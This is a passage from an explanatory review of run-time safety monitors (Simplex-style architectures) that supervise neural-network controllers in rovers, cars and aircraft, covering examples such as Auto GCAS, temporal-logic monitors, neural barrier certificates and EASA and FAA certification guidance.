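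*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a small rover that has to reach a target without hitting obstacles. The rover needs 0.2 metres to brake from its top speed of 0.8 m/s. The monitor adds a safety distance of 0.2 metres and another 0.01 metres for blind spots between the sensors, so it takes control if the next step would bring the nearest obstacle within 0.41 metres. It returns control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which guarantees that it won't have to intervene again for at least four steps.

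A training program also updates the rover's network while the fallback drives. It simulates what the network would have done and penalises actions that would have triggered the monitor. After about 71,000 updates, the share of test runs in which the network would have triggered the monitor fell from 10 per cent to 0.8 per cent, and the share that reached the target rose from 86.5 to 97 per cent. The obstacles were the same in training and testing, so the improvement may be smaller with different obstacles. The safety proof doesn't depend on this improvement, because the monitor checks the retrained network in the same way.

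The penalty was essential. In another experiment, on a pendulum task, Phan and colleagues replaced each unrecoverable action during training with the fallback's action and trained the network on the replacement. These networks produced an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, while networks trained on their own actions, with a penalty for the unrecoverable ones, produced none. A network that trains behind a monitor may come to depend on it if the training data don't show which actions the monitor corrected.

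Their third system, an artificial pancreas, shows why a monitor sometimes has to act long before anything goes wrong. Its fallback can turn off the insulin pump but can't remove insulin the patient has already received, so the monitor has to predict whether blood sugar will fall too low even with the pump off.

Switching back to the main controller too soon can lead to rapid switching, which can make a system unstable even if both controllers are stable on their own. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for a delivery robot that has to stay within a metre of its planned path on a pavement. The researchers simulated the fallback controller about 1.2 million times, from a grid of starting states on random paths. The fallback failed to settle on the path from some of these states, so they limited the main controller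 to a smaller region that excludes them. From within that region, the fallback needed at most 12.45 seconds to settle, so it drives for at least that long after every intervention.

The table gives the results on a simulated square track with sharp corners. The researchers stopped one network's training early to make it drive badly.

| Controller | Largest distance from the path | Average speed |
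|---|---|---|
| Badly trained network | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s |
| The same, with the monitor | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s |
| Fully trained network | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
| The same, with the monitor | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |
| Fallback alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |

On this track, the monitor kept both networks within the limit, but the robot then drove hardly any faster than with the fallback alone and strayed further from the path. On a gently curving track, the robot kept nearly all its speed with the fully trained network, so how much the monitor slows the robot depends heavily on the task.

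Both monitored robots exceeded the largest distance the simulations had predicted, 0.681 metres. Jäger and colleagues explain that the corners created situations the simulations had not covered. Sampling 1.2 million runs doesn't prove that a set is recoverable, and here the robots stayed within the one-metre limit only because it left a margin above the predicted distance.

### Monitors for patterns over time

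The monitors described so far use the current state to predict the next ones, but some faults only become apparent over several seconds. A controller may correct one bad estimate from a camera-based neural network by itself, but the same error lasting ten seconds could steer an aircraft off the runway.

He, Schumann and Yu, in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, use a program called R2U2 to monitor a network that guides an aircraft along the runway centreline. R2U2 evaluates temporal logic formulas, usually once or ten times a second. Many of them refer to the past, because a monitor can't observe the future. For the estimated heading error $h$, one formula is

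$$|h| \le 10^\circ \;\;\lor\;\; \neg\, \mathbf{H}_{[2\,\text{s}]}\big(|h| > 10^\circ\big),$$

where $\mathbf{H}_{[2\,\text{s}]}$ means "at every moment in the last 2 seconds". The formula fails only if the error has been too large for the whole two seconds. Others allow at most three such short errors in 20 seconds, or raise an alarm if a large heading error lasts about ten seconds. When an important formula fails, the system can switch to a fallback, such as estimating the position from speed and heading, or stopping and calling a remote operator.

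Longer waiting times cause fewer false alarms but delay the response. At its maximum taxi speed of 5 m/s, an aircraft with a heading error of 10 degrees would drift about 8.7 metres sideways in ten seconds. If the limit is 40 feet (12.2 metres) from the centreline, an aircraft already 4 metres off would cross it before this alarm sounded. A separate limit on the offset could trigger an alarm sooner.

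He and colleagues chose their thresholds with a statistical analysis of flight simulator runs. Almost no runs succeeded with a limit of 30 feet, about half did at 40 feet, and all did at 50. The system performed well only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. Images from earlier in the morning were too dark, and by 3 p.m. the aircraft's shadow was in the picture. They also found that a spot of dirt on the lens is often harmless but is dangerous near the horizon or close to the front wheel. The monitor can therefore ignore harmless spots instead of rejecting every dirty lens.

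None of this proves that the aircraft will stay on the runway. R2U2 can evaluate a formula correctly even if the formula is too weak or the alarm comes too late. To prove safety, engineers would still have to show that the fallback can recover from every state in which an alarm may sound. The monitor in the case study also reads the offset and heading from the network itself, so it would miss an estimate that is steady and plausible but wrong. He and colleagues say that a more realistic version would add signals such as GPS and runway maps.

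In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann describe a later version that first switches to a second network that works better in the current conditions. In one example, it switches only if the image has been poor for 10 seconds and the second network has been inactive for 20 seconds. They leave the possibly harmful effects of switching to future work.

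*Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes a monitor that Collins Aerospace built for a similar taxiing system. The monitor slows or stops the aircraft depending on its predicted offset from the centreline. The company also generated critical components together with proofs of their correctness, which makes faults in those components less likely. The prediction still has to be right.

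### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has the longest service record of the monitors described here. It saved the unconscious F-16 pilot mentioned in the first section, whose aircraft fell more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds and pulled out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. DefenceTalk reports that the US Air Force wanted such a system because 34 of its working F-16s flew into the ground between 1992 and 2004, killing 24 people.

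The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began recovering immediately, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain. The designers chose one fixed manoeuvre over an optimised one because they could verify it beforehand and pilots already knew it from training.

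Hobbs and colleagues list the main requirements for the aircraft collision avoidance system in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because pilots can turn the system off, which leaves them with no protection. One pilot in a study said that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off. The priorities are different for lift doors, because closing on a person can injure them, while reopening needlessly only delays the lift by a few seconds.

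To find out when an intervention is needless, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. For each pull-up, the researchers calculated how many seconds later the same manoeuvre would have just scraped the ground. They settled on a limit of 1.5 seconds, because an alert pilot would already have reacted by then and an automatic pull-up would not get in the way. The system therefore has to act within the last 1.5 seconds in which a pull-up can still avoid the ground, which is about 300 metres of flight at 400 knots. For low flying, pilots can choose a setting with smaller margins and less protection.

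The system also switches itself off during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speed, and when a subsystem it relies on has failed. If the navigation system reported the wrong attitude, an automatic recovery could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. These counts are strong evidence that the system works in real emergencies, but they exclude crashes it failed to prevent, so they can't be used to calculate its success rate. The system has been on the F-35 since 2019, and Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will begin fitting it to two more types of aircraft.

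### Several monitors in one system

An aircraft that has to avoid both the ground and other aircraft needs more than one monitor, and a manoeuvre that satisfies one can violate another. For example, diving away from another aircraft at low altitude can cause a crash into the ground. The Air Force's combined system for ground and air collisions therefore excludes any avoidance manoeuvre that would hit the ground. A combined system produces better decisions but, according to Hobbs and colleagues, takes much more time and money to develop. Separate monitors are easier to verify and replace, but they need a rule for which one takes priority when they conflict. One design deals with the most urgent danger first, so the aircraft may leave its permitted airspace to avoid hitting the ground.

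Monitors can also depend on each other. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a rover that must never run out of power. One monitor watches the battery and, when the charge runs low, sends the rover back to the last charging station. This works only if the trip back uses no more energy than the trip out, which only the navigation system's fallback controller guarantees. If the battery monitor switched to its fallback but the navigation system didn't, the rover could take a longer route back and run out of power on the way. The proof that the rover never runs out of power therefore relies on both switching together.

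## Why are verified monitors usually built around simpler models?

The proved monitors in the previous section work with distances, speeds and braking strengths. Their proofs assume nothing about the controller's network except that it may output any action in its allowed range. This is about the crudest possible over-approximation of a network, but it requires no analysis of the network itself.

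Leaving out the network makes the verification problem much smaller. The braking monitor has two variables and a few constants, while the smallest perception network in the camera-based braking problem has 98,000 parameters and takes 3,072 colour values as input. Even without the network, though, finding the recoverable set can still be infeasible for a plant with many state variables.

### What a simple model saves

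A simple model also makes the requirement easy to write down. "The gap stays positive" can be written as a formula, unlike "notice every pedestrian". Zheng and colleagues point out that safety requirements concern objects, distances and rules, not pixels. They add that a monitor can't check every requirement while the system runs, since some depend on hidden physical quantities or future events. For example, the braking proof depends on the grip of the road ahead, which a car can measure properly only by braking.

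The proof still holds after engineers retrain the controller, because it covers any controller that respects the acceleration limit. It may not hold after they retrain the perception network. If the monitor allows for a measurement error of 1 metre and the new network is sometimes wrong by 3 metres, the proof's assumption is false. Zheng and colleagues suggest that engineers may not have to verify the whole system again if they can show that the updated component still meets the conditions the other components rely on. A line of code that caps the acceleration is enough for a controller, but engineers have to collect new evidence about a perception network's errors.

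The need for predictable running time is not a reason to keep neural networks out of monitors. A feedforward network carries out the same operations for every input, so each check takes about the same time, as it does with a fixed formula. Predictability is a reason not to search for proofs on board, because the time a verifier needs is much harder to predict and depends on how many cases the search has to split.

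### The monitor as ordinary aircraft software

Aviation authorities already use the standard DO-178C to approve conventional software. Its levels range from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, down to D, for software whose failure would have minor effects. For large passenger aircraft, catastrophic failures must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Developers write requirements, refine them into detailed ones, and trace each piece of code back to the requirement it serves.

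A neural network fits this procedure badly. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights. Testers also normally measure how much of a program their tests exercise, but a single test can reach 100 per cent of a network because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree.

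In *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues show how a monitor could meet 16 of the standard's objectives. They write its rules in RTLola, a language in which each definition computes a stream of values from sensor readings. One rule counts the position reports received in the last 10 seconds and raises an alarm if there are none. The compiler checks that every value has a unique result, works out the order of evaluation and calculates how much memory the monitor needs. It then produces readable Rust code, with comments that link each function to its rule.

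The monitor can allow the developer to assign the complex function a lower assurance level, but the monitor itself must meet the highest level the function requires. Keeping the monitor small makes this practical but doesn't guarantee it. One of the printed RTLola rules is supposed to raise an alarm if the error in another aircraft's bearing exceeds 0.8 degrees at long range. Its inequality is reversed, so as printed it raises the alarm when the error is within the limit. The printed Rust code that calculates this error applies the arctangent to one constant instead of the whole fraction. At 20 nautical miles it would return −1.56, while the formula gives 0.01.

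These are probably slips in an illustration, not faults in a working monitor. They still show that a formal language removes ambiguity but doesn't prevent mistakes, and that the paper's rationale for several objectives, "automated compilation ensures compliance", holds only if the compiler is correct. Torens and colleagues mention qualifying the compiler as a tool under a separate standard, but leave that to future work. A reviewer can find both slips in a few minutes by comparing the code with the requirement, which is an advantage of small monitors, because nobody could check a file of weights this way.

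### When the monitor and the network share a blind spot

Suppose a car has one camera, and the same perception network supplies both the controller and the monitor. A person steps into the road and the network doesn't detect them. The controller maintains the car's speed, the monitor calculates a large spare distance, and the car hits the person. The monitor's proof is valid, but the distance it assumed was wrong. A wider margin would help if the estimate were a few metres off, but not if the network missed the person entirely, because there would be no distance to subtract the margin from.

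Such failures may not show up in accuracy figures. The 98,000-parameter network has a mean distance error of 0.384 metres. It would have the same mean if 99 of every 100 estimates were wrong by 8.5 centimetres and the other by 30 metres. An engineer therefore can't use the mean error as the worst-case bound in a proof.

Large errors are most dangerous when they come in a row. At 20 m/s and 20 checks a second, the vehicle travels about a metre for each bad estimate, so a margin can cover a few of them but not the long run that minutes of fog or low sun can cause.

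The usual remedy is a second source of information. Most airliners broadcast their position through a system called ADS-B. The reports are precise, but a faulty or malicious transmitter can send false ones. Torens and colleagues base their monitor on a standard that requires another sensor to confirm ADS-B reports. The two sources must agree to within a quarter of a nautical mile in distance and 200 feet in altitude, and the monitor must repeat the check every 10 seconds. At the highest closing speed the standard assumes, 600 knots, two aircraft get about 1.7 nautical miles closer in that time. If the second sensor doesn't confirm a report, a collision avoidance system may still show a caution, but it may not manoeuvre automatically. The check can't reveal an aircraft that neither source has picked up.

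A second sensor helps only to the extent that it catches what the first one misses. If each misses one obstacle in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in a million. But if the second sensor also misses half of the obstacles that the first one misses, for example because heavy rain hides them from both, both miss one in 2,000, which is 500 times as often. Aviation standards let redundant components jointly meet a safety requirement only if the developer accounts for such common causes of failure. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) studies a hypothetical system with cameras on the aircraft's nose and both wings. Dirt on one lens would leave the other two cameras working, but snow on the runway's centreline would affect all three.

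### Wide margins and missing fallbacks

A simple monitor has to assume the weakest brakes, the longest delay and the largest measurement error all at once, although they rarely coincide. If the smallest error bound that holds for a perception network is 10 metres, the car has to keep an extra 10 metres of distance even when the estimate is perfect. In dense traffic, other drivers would move into the gap and trigger the monitor again. A more detailed model, such as one that includes the measured slope of the road, would allow smaller margins, but it would add variables to the proof and another sensor to trust.

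For many tasks, no known fallback is safe from every state. A delivery robot can stop, but stopping is risky for a car in the fast lane of a motorway, and a two-legged robot may fall over if it freezes mid-step.

Torens and colleagues avoid the problem because their system only advises a pilot who can see the surrounding traffic. When the position data look doubtful, the monitor can switch off the advice or restrict it, for instance to climbing and descending, and the pilot is effectively the fallback. Withholding advice would not be enough if air taxis flew without pilots on board, as the industry wants.

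### Checking a neural certificate during flight

A verified monitor can still contain a neural network if a verifier has proved the necessary property beforehand, as it did for some of the small certificates in the section on unlimited time. When a certificate is too large to verify beforehand, the monitor can instead check just the part that is relevant at the moment.

*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* gives a simple estimate of how much checking could be avoided. On a grid with 100 points per variable, a verifier has to check a condition at $10^{12}$ points to cover six variables, but at only about 100 points to cover a single path. The actual reduction is smaller because the future path is unknown and the monitor has to check a region around it.

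The method uses a ReLU network as the barrier certificate $B$, which should be negative on every unsafe state. At each control step the monitor does the following:

1. It computes a region that contains every state the system could reach within the look-ahead time, using the plant's equations and the limits on the control inputs.
2. If the region contains no unsafe state, the system is safe for that time and the check ends.
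3. Otherwise, it searches between the current state and an unsafe one for a point on the certificate's boundary, where $B = 0$.
4. Around that point, the same neurons are on and $B$ is linear, so the monitor can check the certificate's conditions with linear inequalities. It then moves to neighbouring pieces, where one neuron has switched, and continues across the part of the boundary inside the region.
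5. If any piece fails, it raises a warning, and a fallback can take over.

Steps 1 and 2 use only the model of the plant, so this monitor also starts with a simple model and examines the network only when that model isn't enough.

The proof must account for timing. If the fallback needs $h$ seconds of warning and the monitor reads the state every $\varepsilon$ seconds, each check must look $h + 2\varepsilon$ seconds ahead. One $\varepsilon$ allows for computation time and the other for the wait until the next result. The monitor is sound if the region contains all possible states, the check of the certificate is correct, and every check finishes within $\varepsilon$.

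The researchers tried the method on a simulated satellite that approaches another one and has to stay within a permitted region. The model has six state variables and a control step of 0.1 seconds. They simulated 323 runs for each of four certificates:

| Certificate network | Verification before flight | Runs with a warning, looking 4 s ahead | Runs with a warning, looking 20 s ahead | Average time per check at 20 s |
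|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 neurons | proved in 50 s | 0 | 0 | 4.1 ms |
| 4 layers of 8 | proved in 253 s | 0 | 0 | 8.2 ms |
| 8 layers of 16 | no answer after 2 hours | 5 | 164 | 4.0–7.8 ms |
| 16 layers of 16 | refuted in 6 s | 5 | 181 | 4.4–8.9 ms |

Where the table gives two times, the longer one is for runs with a warning. The published counts for the third network at 20 seconds add up to only 306 runs, so its figure of 164 is less certain than the others.

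A warning means that the certificate fails somewhere in the predicted region, not that the satellite was about to leave its permitted region. With the refuted certificate, 142 runs had no warning even at 20 seconds, so a certificate that is wrong somewhere can still be adequate for much of the space. For the third network, the monitor found faults in a few milliseconds per step, although two hours of offline verification had produced no answer. But a run without warnings proves nothing about the rest of the state space.

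The reported times are averages, but soundness requires every check to finish within 0.1 seconds. The researchers acknowledge that the work increases near the edge of the certified set, where the monitor may have to check many pieces, and that the fallback may not always have enough time there. A designer could treat a late result as a warning, much as the black-box Simplex design treats a late check as a rejection. That would restore the guarantee if the fallback still worked from that state, which the monitor doesn't prove.

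### Monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of monitor is designed to detect inputs unlike a network's training data. It may examine the input itself or the activations, the values the network's neurons produce.

For example, an engineer could record which of 20 chosen neurons are on for each of 10,000 training pictures. The monitor then warns if a new picture produces a combination that isn't on the list. Since 20 neurons have 1,048,576 combinations, the list contains less than 1 per cent of them, and many harmless pictures may trigger a warning. The engineer could also accept any combination that differs from a listed one in at most two neurons. But each listed combination has 210 such neighbours, so the longer list might include every combination, and the monitor would then never warn.

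Other monitors score how unusual each picture is and warn when the score exceeds a threshold. Conformal prediction, explained earlier, can limit the rate of false alarms on new pictures from the same source as the calibration pictures. But at 20 pictures a second, keeping false alarms to an average of one an hour requires a rate of 1 in 72,000 pictures.

A verifier can prove that such a monitor applies its rule correctly. If the list records the state of every ReLU in the network, the network is a single affine map for each listed combination, so a verifier can also bound the network's output for all inputs that produce that combination.

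Nobody can prove in general that the monitor catches the inputs on which the network fails. The limit on false alarms covers only familiar pictures, but the monitor is meant to catch unfamiliar ones, which could be anything. Networks also make mistakes on familiar pictures. And a monitor that reads activations can miss the same things the network misses. If the first layers turn a picture of an empty road and a picture of a pedestrian in dark clothes into the same numbers, the activations in all later layers will also be the same, and a monitor that reads only those layers can't tell the pictures apart.

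Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, nevertheless consider it essential to check that inputs come from the expected distribution, because statistical guarantees about a network's performance apply only to such inputs. The check doesn't replace those guarantees.

When a model has only a few input variables, the monitor can check exactly whether an input lies in the set for which the verifier proved a property. That set is usually a box covering each variable's range in the training data. Liu, in *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, points out that aircraft sensor readings are often strongly correlated, so a box would include combinations such as high altitude with high air pressure, where a counterexample would be meaningless. Liu instead proposes the convex hull of the data, the smallest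 convex set that contains all the points, which current verifiers can handle directly. The hull wouldn't work well for camera images, which have so many dimensions that almost every new image would probably fall outside it.

### A proposal for foundation-model controllers

The case for a separate monitor is strongest when there is no prospect of verifying the controller, as with foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of text, pictures or robot data. Zheng and colleagues propose surrounding them with the Simplex arrangement. The foundation model would help interpret the scene and plan, while a monitor would check stated safety conditions and could block single actions or hand control to a verified controller, which might brake, hover or abort the mission.

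This is a research agenda, with no experiments on the complete design. Its monitor would read a symbolic world model, which is an explicit list of objects, their positions and the relations between them. Requirements are much easier to state for such a list than for pixels. But neural perception models would fill in the list, so it would omit any pedestrian they missed. Zheng and colleagues recognise that perception errors carry over, and they want each component to report "unknown" when its assumptions fail, which helps only if the component can detect the failure.

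The agenda also proposes setting some of the monitor's thresholds by testing, such as how much uncertainty is acceptable before the fallback takes over, and states that these thresholds are not formal guarantees. It assumes that a verified fallback exists, which is plausible for a drone that can hover over an empty field but less so for a household robot carrying a pan of hot oil.

### What aviation authorities accept and ask for

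The European regulator EASA has considered formal verification of networks themselves. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, its 2023 study with Collins Aerospace, applied formal verification to a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance on the ground. The study concluded that formal methods can provide evidence of stability, robustness and intended behaviour for some of EASA's objectives, but that the tools need further development to handle larger models. EASA planned to use the study in a research project on concrete ways to meet those objectives, and has since published that project's final report. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026), regulatory guidelines still don't specify which tools and methods to use.

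EASA is still developing its guidance. Its 2024 concept paper covers AI that assists people or works with them. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a new issue that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations in which the human is remote or absent. Consultation on it closed in August. Separately, EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that this first proposal covers assistance and human-AI teaming, and that a second is to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) listed questions for authorities to ask applicants, including how they detect unexpected behaviour and changes in the data after deployment.

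Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only applications whose machine-learning parts are below levels A and B, and only those trained offline on labelled data. A developer can't claim a lower level just because the network is a small part of a larger system. For the most critical functions, conventional monitor software therefore has an established route to approval that the network it supervises lacks. ED-324, the joint industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, won't immediately change this, because its first version covers only levels C and D, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and lists a separate report on reinforcement learning as expected in mid-2027.

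The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works case by case. It has agreed with Collins on how to show compliance for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The function is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The FAA also wants evidence about the finished network, not just about how the developer built it. The characteristics it lists include sensitivity to input changes, which a verifier can bound, and expected error, a statistical measure that gives no worst-case bound.

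More critical uses are still at the research stage. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, the FAA-sponsored study with the three cameras, assumes level A to test how engineers might argue that such a system is safe, and states that it isn't FAA policy. Another US government report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), assesses run-time assurance as one way to reduce the risk and recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI.
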